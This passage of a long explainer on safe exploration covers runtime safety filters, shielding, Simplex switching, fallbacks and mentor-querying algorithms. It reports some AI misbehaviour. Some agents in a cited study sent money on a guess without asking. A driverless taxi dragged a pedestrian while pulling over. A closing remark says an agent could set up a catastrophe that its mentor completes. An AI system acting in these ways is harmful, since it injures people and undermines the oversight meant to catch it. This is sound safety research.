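The logarithms also weaken the bound. Even for n = 1, they multiply it by about 190 at a million steps. If the constants are close to 1, the bound is then weaker than the one for an agent that always abstains, which loses at most 1 per step. The theorem shows that cautious learning eventually helps, but it guarantees little over realistic horizons. Liaw and Plaut suggest that an algorithm could do better by using what it learns in one cube to judge neighboring cubes.

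Their notion of catastrophe is also weaker than a trap. A loss of T in one step ruins a run of T steps, but a long enough run would absorb it. The guarantee is sublinear regret, so total harm may keep growing. The model also treats abstaining as harmless, which is not true of a robot that stops in the road.

### Do worst-case theorems matter in real environments?

It is reasonable not to read the 32% as a forecast, since no pavement has 100,000 regions whose safe actions depend on coin tosses. The example with a single secret interval is harder to dismiss, because real environments do contain rare exceptions, like the glass doors at one site in 50. The theorems show that a guarantee has to depend on some fact about the environment that rules such cases out, and researchers have proposed several. They don't show that real environments are this bad.

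*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), for example, introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a few states and actions known to be safe. It assumes that safety varies regularly, so it can judge neighbouring states before visiting them. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent instead relies on a prior belief about how the environment works. It considers only policies that would let it return to its starting state with a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm applies a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

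| Result | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor, local generalization, and a policy class simple enough for ordinary online learning |
| Liaw and Plaut | Harmless abstention, a familiar point where acting is beneficial, rewards that change gradually, and independent inputs |
| Kosoy | An adviser that never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally, and finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses |
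| Thomas and colleagues | A list of violations, a limit on how long they take to follow, and a model that never excludes the true next state |
| *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* | A safe starting set and a regular safety function |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior belief about the environment that links states, so that the agent can learn about a place before going there |

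A designer can verify some of these assumptions before deployment. Engineers can measure how long a car takes to stop, and an operator can confirm that a starting position is safe. Others concern places where the agent has never been. Local generalization has to hold at a kerb that appears in no recording, and a prior belief has to allow for glass doors that nobody has mentioned. Designers cannot test these assumptions with data from familiar states, and testing them directly could cause the accidents that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

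## What if stopping or waiting is itself dangerous?

If a classifier abstains on a scan, a radiologist can read the same scan an hour later, but a robot that abstains halfway across a road is still on the road with traffic approaching. Definitions of selective risk exclude abstentions, and Liaw and Plaut's agent earns zero whenever it abstains. In a trajectory, however, each abstention starts a fallback, which is whatever happens in place of the system's own action, and that fallback can fail.

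The delivery robot abstains on 100 of its 1,000 decisions. If its fallback leads to catastrophe 1% of the time, independently on each occasion, the abstentions alone give it a trajectory risk of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This is more than the 59% that comes from its 900 actions. Together they make 85%.

With this fallback, abstaining more often makes the robot less safe. Cutting its actions from 900 to 450 raises the trajectory risk from 85% to 99.7%, whereas the same cut lowered the risk to 36% when abstaining was harmless. An abstention helps only if the action it replaces would have failed more than 1% of the time, so a designer needs to know how often the fallback fails to choose a sensible rejection threshold. For 100 abstentions to carry a total risk of 1%, the fallback can fail only about once in 10,000 uses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 uses without a failure.

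### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | The system skips the step or quits the task | The situation gets worse in the meantime, or a half-finished job does harm |
| Stopping manoeuvre | The system brings itself to rest | There is too little room, the stopping place is dangerous, or the manoeuvre itself hurts someone |
| Backup policy | A simpler controller takes over and keeps running | It starts from a state it cannot handle, or it crashes |
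| Human takeover | A person takes control | The person reacts too late, knows too little or makes a poor decision |

A null action has the same effect as a stopping manoeuvre for a parked robot, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving if its software sends no command. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a backup policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a preset roll and pull-up to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. Conformal policy control uses a known safe policy in a similar way.

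### Acting only while the fallback still works

How often a real fallback fails depends on the state in which it starts. For example, standing still is safe on the pavement but dangerous in the middle of the road. A system can therefore limit its risk by staying out of states from which its fallback would probably fail.

Suppose that the fallback, once started, stays in control for the rest of the deployment. Let G be the set of states from which it avoids catastrophe with probability at least 1 − β. The system starts in G, and in state s it may take action a only if

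Pr(s′ ∈ G | s, a) ≥ 1 − α

where s′ is the next state. If the action it prefers fails this test, it starts the fallback. For a deployment with at most N actions,

trajectory risk ≤ αN + β

The argument has three steps:

1. No fallback can undo a catastrophe, so a state in which one has already happened is not in G. As long as the system has stayed in G, it has been safe.
2. Each action leads out of G with probability at most α. By the union bound, the chance that any of the N actions does so is at most αN.
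3. If none does, the system is still in G when it starts the fallback, which then fails with probability at most β.

If the fallback returns control after each abstention, it succeeds only if it also brings the system back into G. With at most k abstentions, the bound becomes αN + βk. The delivery robot has N = 900 and k = 100. If its owner splits a total risk of 1% evenly between the two terms, about one action in 180,000 can be allowed to leave G, and one fallback in 20,000 can be allowed to fail. Making the first abstention final would reduce the second term from 100β to β, but a robot that abstains on one decision in ten would then end its deployment at the tenth decision, on average.

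This bound does not include the robot's ordinary error rate, because reparable errors no longer count. After a wrong turn that leaves the robot in G, no catastrophe has occurred and the fallback still works. The limit α must also hold for every action the system takes, in the state where it takes it, and not just on average, so the bound still holds under policy-induced distribution shift. Because G refers to one particular fallback, it avoids the problem in Moldovan and Abbeel's example, where the same first action is safe under one later policy and fatal under another.

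The braking car from the previous section shows how the test works. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so if its fallback is to brake, G contains every state with at least 25 metres of clear road. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, or every 2 metres, and a pedestrian is standing 40 metres ahead. It can drive on for seven decisions, which brings it to 26 metres from the pedestrian. Driving on for an eighth would leave 24 metres, which is too short to stop in, so it brakes and stops one metre from the pedestrian.

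The test also helps the robot beside the steep kerb, whose confidence gave no warning before its wrong turn. Turning leads to a state outside G, so the test rules it out however confident the robot is. If the wheels skid over the edge once in 1,000 steps whatever the robot decides, driving along that kerb cannot meet a limit of 1 in 180,000, and the robot has to take another route.

All this requires predicting where each action leads, including in places the system has never visited. Methods for ensuring the condition holds differ mainly in how much knowledge of the dynamics they need for that prediction.

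### Working out the safe set in advance

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible G from equations of motion. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a version for discrete time steps. The function f gives the next state from the current state s, the action a and a disturbance d, such as a gust of wind, which the designer can bound but not predict. A margin g(s) is negative if s is a failure and otherwise shows how far away failure is. The value of a state is then the smallest margin that the system can guarantee from there on:

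V(s) = min( g(s), max_a min_d V(f(s, a, d)) )

The inner minimum takes the worst disturbance for each action. To solve the equation, one starts with V = g and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing. Each pass extends the lookahead by one step and marks more states from which failure is unavoidable. The states with V ≥ 0 form G. During operation, a safety filter allows an action if V would still be at least zero after the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest available action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the least restrictive control law, since it overrides the task policy only when the policy's action fails that test.

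If the equations are right and every disturbance stays within its bound, α and β are both zero, so the trajectory risk is zero over any horizon. But a generous bound can make the system more cautious than conditions require. If rain can halve the car's braking power, stopping takes 50 metres, and a filter that allows for rain has to keep that distance on dry days too. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a remedy that narrows the range of possible dynamics as data come in. For complicated systems, designers often train a neural network to approximate V. An approximation can wrongly place a state in G, and the system will then rely on a fallback that does not work.

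Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a finite description. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a list of safety rules and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of everything the environment might do. It treats safety as a game in which the environment makes any move the abstraction allows and the system responds. The winning region contains the states from which the system can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. A shield blocks exactly the actions that could lead out of this region. It can give a learning agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one.

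Their example is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. It holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99 but fill one at 94.

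Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules as long as the abstraction is correct. The proof does not cover behaviour that the abstraction rules out, because any such behaviour counts as a win for the system in the game. A faulty pump that delivered 3 litres per second would be one such case, and opening the valve at 93 would then overflow the tank.

Ordinary shields of this kind also have to treat every possible move as equally serious, however improbable. A shield that uses probabilities can be less strict, but Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these probabilities are seldom known. Their shield needs only a set of transition probabilities that contains the true ones. It admits exactly the policies that meet the required safety probability under the worst member of the set. Sampling methods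 can construct such a set from data, with a known chance that it omits the true probabilities, and that chance must be counted in the total risk.

### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which engineers use for aircraft and other physical systems, starts from an existing backup policy. An advanced controller performs well but is unverified, a simpler baseline controller is proven safe, and a decision module switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as a set of admissible states that the system never leaves once the baseline controller takes over. This set is a G with β = 0. A common rule is to switch to the baseline controller as soon as the system comes within some margin of the set's edge, based on how far the state can move in one time step. For the car, that margin is 2 metres, so it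 brakes once it has less than 27 metres of clear road.

The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on it. The proof does depend on the recoverable set, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can characterise this set. The baseline controller takes over needlessly if they draw the set too small and too late if they draw it too large.

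*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller beforehand. The system checks commands while it runs. It prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them occasionally issued unsafe commands. Architectures of this type check a whole sequence of commands before committing to it. If a check takes too long, they carry out a stored sequence that has already passed.

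*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stabilise under the baseline controller before switching back, and sets a minimum average time between switches. Switching back and forth increases k in the bound αN + βk, so the fallback has more chances to fail.

The switch and the baseline controller also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three components share an operating system, one crash can disable both controllers, so the assumption that β is zero fails just when the baseline controller is needed.

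### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have neither a verified controller nor a complete model. Return-to-safety methods use a route back to safety as the fallback. Moldovan and Abbeel's version requires the agent to have a good chance of returning home if somebody recalls it at a random moment. To make planning feasible, their algorithm replaces the environments allowed by the agent's prior belief with a single average one, and subtracts a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. The penalty is large enough that any plan meeting this stricter requirement is also safe under the original belief.

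*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the SafeMDP algorithm visits is safe, however long it explores. The algorithm enters a state only if the state is probably safe, can be reached through safe states, and has a safe route back. The guarantee assumes that the safety function is regular, the noise in the agent's measurements is bounded, and each action has a deterministic outcome that the agent knows in advance.

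The algorithm's designers tested it on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars that included a crater that a rover could not climb out of. A version without the return condition never attempted a slope that was too steep, but it soon got stuck. The full algorithm explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

However, this experiment did not use the margins the theorem requires. Every step beyond the known safe area uses up part of the allowance δ, so the full guarantee makes the rover very cautious. The designers used a fixed margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, which aims for safety in each round rather than over all rounds together. Under their statistical model, a move that barely passes this test has about an 8% chance of breaking the limit. They left some room for error by setting the limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30. Moldovan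 and Abbeel's condition also applies to each new plan separately, so it has the same weakness as the robot that replans its path with a fresh risk allowance each time.

| Method | What it must know about the dynamics | When the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and a bound on disturbances | A disturbance exceeds its bound |
| Shielding | Everything the environment might do, at a coarse level | The environment does something else |
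| Robust shielding | A set that contains the true transition probabilities | The true probabilities lie outside the set |
| Simplex | From which states the baseline controller can recover | The recoverable set is too large, or the switch or baseline controller crashes |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A prior belief about transition probabilities | The belief is wrong |
| SafeMDP | Where every action leads, and how abruptly safety can change | An action has an unexpected result, or safety changes more abruptly |

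### Quitting as a null action

Language-model agents, which work through software tools, rarely have a model of the dynamics from which to compute G. The simplest fallback is to quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions were harmless but incomplete. In one task, the user wanted to transfer an entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two. An agent without the option to quit guessed and sent the money, while one explicitly told to quit when in doubt stopped and asked which address was right.

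Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Merely telling the agents that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Safety without the option | Safety with explicit instructions | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
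| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The safety score covers only the risks of tool calls the agent executes. An agent that quits before its first call gets the maximum score, whatever happens to the user afterwards. This is reasonable for the Bitcoin transfer, because the money stays where it is. But the simulated tools also include traffic control and an emergency dispatch system, where doing nothing can be fatal. Bonagiri and colleagues show that quitting prevents many harmful actions, but they did not measure how often quitting causes harm, so their results don't give an estimate of β.

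### A stopping manoeuvre that added to the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran over her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, severely injuring her. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that it dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

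Pulling over is often a good fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Here the null action, staying put, would have avoided further injury and pulling over could not, but the taxi's software mistook its state for another. The bound αN + β assumes that the system correctly identifies whether it is in G. If it can get this wrong, the probability of that error must be added to the bound. Such errors are most likely after something unusual happens, which is also when the system most needs its fallback.

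We can't estimate from a single crash how often pull-over manoeuvres do harm, but this one shows how easily evidence about fallbacks can go missing. NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports left out what happened after the initial impact. Anyone who compiled statistics from those reports would have counted the collision but not the failure of the fallback. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software and later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting, not for the design of the manoeuvre.

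### When the fallback is a person

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of handing difficult cases to a person by assuming that the person will do as well as they would without the machine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided on treatment for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 based on real cases. There were three possible causes, each calling for a different treatment, and a patient could have several of these causes or none. The clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the last six, 125 clinicians saw all of an AI system's predictions. For the other 134, a message saying that the model deferred to them replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

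The results below are for the conditions on which the system was wrong or abstained.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the system abstained, clinicians no longer gave extra unnecessary treatments, but they still missed more of the necessary ones. Out of every 100 treatments that patients needed, they missed 11 more after an abstention than when they worked without AI. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

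The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The clinicians all saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. They were also answering an online survey, with no patient's health at stake. But the abstention rule was nearly ideal, because Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and the abstentions still changed what the clinicians did. A person's record when working alone is therefore not a reliable estimate of how they will perform as a fallback.

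Unlike the clinicians, a driver who has to take over a moving car cannot take their time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average across 520 cases in earlier studies was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, many drivers took much longer than the mean.

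At 20 metres per second, a car covers 54 metres in 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes as hard as possible, the total stopping distance is about 79 metres. A pedestrian 40 metres away was still outside the danger zone when automatic braking was the fallback, but the same state is far outside G when the driver is the fallback.

Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, which means the car would have to foresee the problem 100 to 300 metres ahead. But drivers may mistake an early warning for a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation.

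People can make bad decisions even when they have enough time. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers read a text in a simulator while the car drove itself at 110 kilometres per hour. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Of the 113 drivers, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars.

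At that speed, a car travels about 244 metres in eight seconds. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have had 161 metres left, and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in 58. Most of those who crashed therefore probably had room to stop but chose to change lanes, or misjudged the gap. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before they changed lanes.

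The 44% crash rate does not apply to takeovers in general. Schnebelen and colleagues picked this scenario because about half the drivers in an earlier study had failed it. On the other hand, they excluded several participants for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, which included losing control of the car and not responding at all. Some automated cars begin to slow down when they send the takeover request, so a distracted driver has more time and the outcome depends less on a split-second choice.

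## Can asking a mentor for help keep the total risk small?

A system that hands difficult cases to a person can cause a catastrophe if the person fails, as many of the drivers and clinicians in the previous section did, or if the system does not ask when it should. Theorists who study mentors mostly set aside the person's failures. They assume the mentor answers at once, and work out how rarely a system can ask without running a serious risk.

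The impossibility theorem described earlier implies that occasional questions and local generalization are not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily irregular. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues proved that the extra risk and the share of steps that include a question can both go to zero as T grows if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. A year later, Plaut and colleagues found a more general proof and extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.

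### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a default learner, which proposes an action at every step, with a distance test, which decides whether to trust the proposal. At each step it does the following:

1. Observe the state and let the default learner propose an action.
2. Among the stored states, find the nearest one for which the mentor gave that same action.
3. If there is none within a distance ε, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store the state with the answer.
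4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. At a random k of the T steps, on average, show the mentor's answer to the default learner, asking for it if necessary.

Suppose a robot's state is its position across the pavement, from 0 at the wall to 1 at the kerb. The mentor drives straight on below 0.80 and steers away from the kerb at 0.80 or above, and ε is 0.05. A short run might look like this, leaving out the random questions:

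| Step | Position | Proposal | Nearest stored state with that answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Straight | None | Asks; the mentor drives straight |
| 2 | 0.53 | Straight | 0.50 | Drives straight |
| 3 | 0.90 | Straight | 0.50 | Asks; the mentor steers |
| 4 | 0.88 | Straight | 0.50 | Asks; the mentor steers |
| 5 | 0.91 | Steer | 0.90 | Steers |
| 6 | 0.78 | Straight | 0.50 | Asks; the mentor drives straight |
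| 7 | 0.81 | Straight | 0.78 | Drives straight, which is a mistake |

At step 4 the robot is only 0.02 from a stored state, but the mentor said to steer there, so that state doesn't support driving straight. At step 7 the robot acts alone and makes a mistake. Because it is 0.03 from a state where driving straight was right, local generalization with L = 1 limits the added risk to three percentage points, and no mistake can add more than five.

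The test does not use the default learner's confidence. The robot that kept driving along the kerb with a confidence of 0.97 would have had to ask the mentor, as long as the distance measure placed the kerb far from every stored stretch of pavement.

### Few mistakes, each of small cost

The default learner limits how many mistakes occur, and the distance test limits what each can cost. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the union bound gives

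trajectory risk ≤ (expected number of mistakes) · L · ε

Both the distance test and the limit on mistakes are necessary. The learner's first mistake could be fatal without the distance test. If its mistakes were not limited, it could take a small risk at each of a million steps, which is how catastrophe becomes almost certain in the impossibility theorem.

The limit on mistakes comes from online learning with full feedback, where the learner sees the right answer after every step. If the mentor's policy lies in a known class with Littlestone dimension d, that limit is d. If the learner instead sees the answer at only k of T steps, chosen at random, it makes at most d mistakes on those k steps. Its proposals do not depend on whether it is about to see an answer, so mistakes are just as frequent on the other steps, and the expected total is at most d · T/k. With d = 3 and an answer at one step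 in ten, the expected total is at most 30 mistakes, however long the run.

Many simple classes, including the class of slopes a robot can climb, have infinite Littlestone dimension. For these, Plaut and colleagues use the VC dimension, also written d, and assume that the states are σ-smooth, meaning that each new state is drawn from a distribution that gives no set of states more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. With full feedback, the number of mistakes is then at most on the order of d log T + 1/σ.

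Within that restriction, the distribution of the next state can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the learner's own actions, so the theorem allows for policy-induced distribution shift. But smoothness excludes some ordinary machines, such as a robot whose motors always put it in exactly the predicted place. The distribution of that robot's next state is a single point, which has probability zero under a uniform reference distribution.

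The distance test adds questions to the mentor. In some cases the default learner's proposal was wrong, and the learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. In the others the proposal was right, and the new state must be more than ε from every earlier state in this group that got the same answer. A bounded space can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, the limit is on the order of 10,000 for each action, regardless of T.

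Lowering ε makes mistakes cheaper but increases the number of questions, and raising k makes mistakes rarer at the same price. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(D+1)) and k = T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)), where D is the dimension of the state space. Up to constants, this gives

extra risk of catastrophe ≤ L · T^(−1/(2D+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

number of questions ≤ T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[wᴰ])

where w is the largest distance between any two states in the run. For a class of finite Littlestone dimension, the same bounds hold for any sequence of states, without the 1/σ terms. The factor wᴰ matters for a robot that keeps moving into new territory. In two dimensions, a region ten times as wide multiplies that part of the bound by 100.

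### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A delivery robot has to deliver parcels as well as avoid catastrophes. The comparison so far covers only how likely the learner and the mentor are to cause a catastrophe in the same states. In a Markov decision process, the learner may already have missed out on better states without causing any accident. For a fair comparison, each must be run separately from the same start.

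Write r(s, a) for the reward, between 0 and 1, sₜ and aₜ for the learner's states and actions, uₜ for the states the mentor would have reached alone, and πᵐ for the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues add and subtract the reward for the mentor's actions in the learner's states, which splits the total regret in two:

state-based regret = E[Σ r(uₜ, πᵐ(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ))]

action-based regret = E[Σ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

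State-based regret measures how much worse the learner's situations are than the mentor's, and action-based regret measures how much worse the learner acts than the mentor would in the learner's situations. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a learner that ends up in Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a state-based regret of T − 1 and an action-based regret of zero, since every action in Hell is equally good.

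Action-based regret is easy to bound, because the learner departs from the mentor only in its few mistakes and each costs at most 1. State-based regret takes a more inventive argument:

1. The learner never observes how likely a catastrophe was, so its behaviour cannot depend on the risks. A single run therefore satisfies the catastrophe bound for every risk function that obeys local generalization.
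2. For each step, pick any set of states and treat landing outside it as the "catastrophe". This is a valid risk function if transition probabilities obey local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action for a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states.
3. The catastrophe bound, R, then limits the total influence of the learner's mistakes on where it ends up. At any step, the chance of finding it in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R.
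4. The expected reward per step therefore differs by at most R because of the states, or by TR over the run.

The total regret has the order of

L · T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

which grows more slowly than T. The algorithm needs no modification, and the result holds even though it never sees a reward.

The third step also bounds trajectory risk directly. Suppose a wrecked robot stays wrecked and the mentor would never wreck it. If R is 0.1, the robot has at most a 10% chance of being wrecked at the end of the run.

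This argument converts a good learner with full feedback into one that asks occasionally, then into one that avoids catastrophe, and then into one that earns high reward. Each conversion works for any algorithm that meets its conditions, so starting with a better learner would improve all the later bounds.

### The size of the bounds over a million steps

The next table sets T to 1,000,000 and ignores constants, logarithms and the factors L, d, 1/σ and w.

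| Dimensions D | Threshold ε | Mistakes | Questions | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the robot asks for help at more than half its steps and still has a risk factor of 0.53. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description of the robot's surroundings. Even with two dimensions, the delivery robot asks 316 questions over its usual 1,000 steps and has a risk factor of 0.32.

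The omitted factors can make the bound vacuous. For a class of Littlestone dimension 10 in two dimensions with L = 1, the limit is 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 to the risk, so the bound on total risk is 100%. With a VC dimension of 2 and σ = 0.1, the factor d log T + 1/σ is about 38, and the bound is 3.8 if the hidden constant is 1. It falls below 1 only after about 40 billion steps, or 130 years at ten decisions per second.

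Choosing a different ε and k does not make the guarantee useful at a million steps. Suppose the owner in this last example wants a risk of 1%. Even if the default learner sees the mentor's answer at every step, there could still be 38 mistakes, so ε would have to be below 0.0003. The distance test could then trigger over ten million questions, more than the run has steps, so the theorem would not guarantee that the robot ever acts alone.

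These are upper bounds, and a real robot could do much better. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no data and has to ask questions across the whole state space. They suggest that recordings made in advance could improve the bounds significantly. The delivery robot has such recordings from its operator, but they would help only in the states the operator visited.

### What the mentor has to be like

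The theorem limits the gap between learner and mentor, so it guarantees a small total risk only if the mentor's total risk is small. A mentor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step has a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps. Any learner would then satisfy a regret bound of 0.005%.

In the model, asking takes no time, but on the road every question risks a failed takeover. If the mentor responds too late once in a million times, 100,000 questions add 9.5% to the trajectory risk, about as much as the algorithm's own risk factor in two dimensions. Lowering ε to make mistakes less harmful would increase this part of the risk.

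The mentor must also follow a fixed rule that gives one action for each state, and that rule must lie in a class the learner knows. Human mentors are less consistent than this. Without this assumption, called realizability, standard learners can make on the order of √T more mistakes over T steps than the best policy in the class, or about 1,000 over a million steps. If each mistake adds ε = 0.01 to the risk bound, those mistakes could add 10, which is ten times the maximum possible probability. Plaut and colleagues note that bounds of this size are too weak for their final result, so their proof needs realizability.

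The basic version of the algorithm handles two possible actions. With more actions, it can run one copy per action, each learning whether the mentor would choose that action, but the total number of mistakes and questions is then the sum over all the copies.

### When distances mislead

If the measured distances are too short by a factor of at most c, the risk bound grows only by the same factor, because a state measured at ε from a stored state can be at most cε away. But if the measure puts a glass door at almost no distance from a clear path, no threshold would make the robot ask for help.

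Full observability rules out a related problem, in which situations that may require different actions look identical to the learner. If dry pavement and black ice produce the same camera image, the robot receives the same state in both cases and treats the mentor's answer on dry pavement as perfect evidence about the ice. This is a bigger problem for the theory if the mentor can see the ice, because there is then no single right answer for each state the learner observes.

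The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. For smooth states, the version that Plaut and colleagues spell out approximates the policy class with a finite list of up to (41T)ᵈ policies, which could be 1.7 quadrillion for d = 2 and T = 1 million steps. They say the method is not ready for practical use.

### Bayesian learners with a mentor

Another group of methods replaces distances with a prior belief over possible environments. Kosoy's agent has N hypotheses, each consisting of the transition probabilities of a finite Markov decision process and a policy for the mentor. The mentor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some fixed probability. The agent proceeds as follows:

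1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to current belief, and plan to follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still in play agrees that the mentor might take this action here. If so, the action is safe, so take it. If not, let the mentor act.
3. Update the belief, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

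The check resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy, but the hypotheses only have to agree on which actions are safe. The agent can therefore try actions that the mentor rarely takes. This lets it compete with the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner nearly matches its mentor. The drawback is a small chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, after which it may make an irreversible error.

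Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon T. Regret grows like T^(3/4) and the number of questions like T^(1/4), or about 32,000 and 32 for a million steps. The exponents don't depend on the state dimension. But the regret bound also contains the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Even with 100 hypotheses, which is very few for a city's pavements, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

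Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses, as long as the set is countable and includes the truth. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the top ones until their total probability reaches β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It tends to ask the mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this worst-case reward, and always asks when the worst-case reward is zero for every policy.

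The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer can recognise within given limits on time and memory. Nobody has to specify E in advance. Consider a model that matches the real world exactly until E occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no observation can tell this model from the truth. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids it or asks. Over the agent's whole lifetime,

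Pr(the agent itself is the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of that model. The bound contains no horizon, so the risk does not add up over time. But w_E is tiny for any rich set of models. If it is one in a billion, a 1% limit requires the agent to prepare for the worst among models that cover all but a hundred-billionth of its belief.

The theorem also depends on who takes the final action. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will therefore become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would be improbable if the mentor made every choice. For a very pessimistic agent, both this result and the safety theorem can hold only if the mentor usually makes the choice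 that brings the observer to 99%. In the same way, an agent could prepare a catastrophe that its mentor completes with an ordinary action. The mentor therefore has to be safe in the situations the agent creates, which is a stronger requirement than being safe when acting alone.

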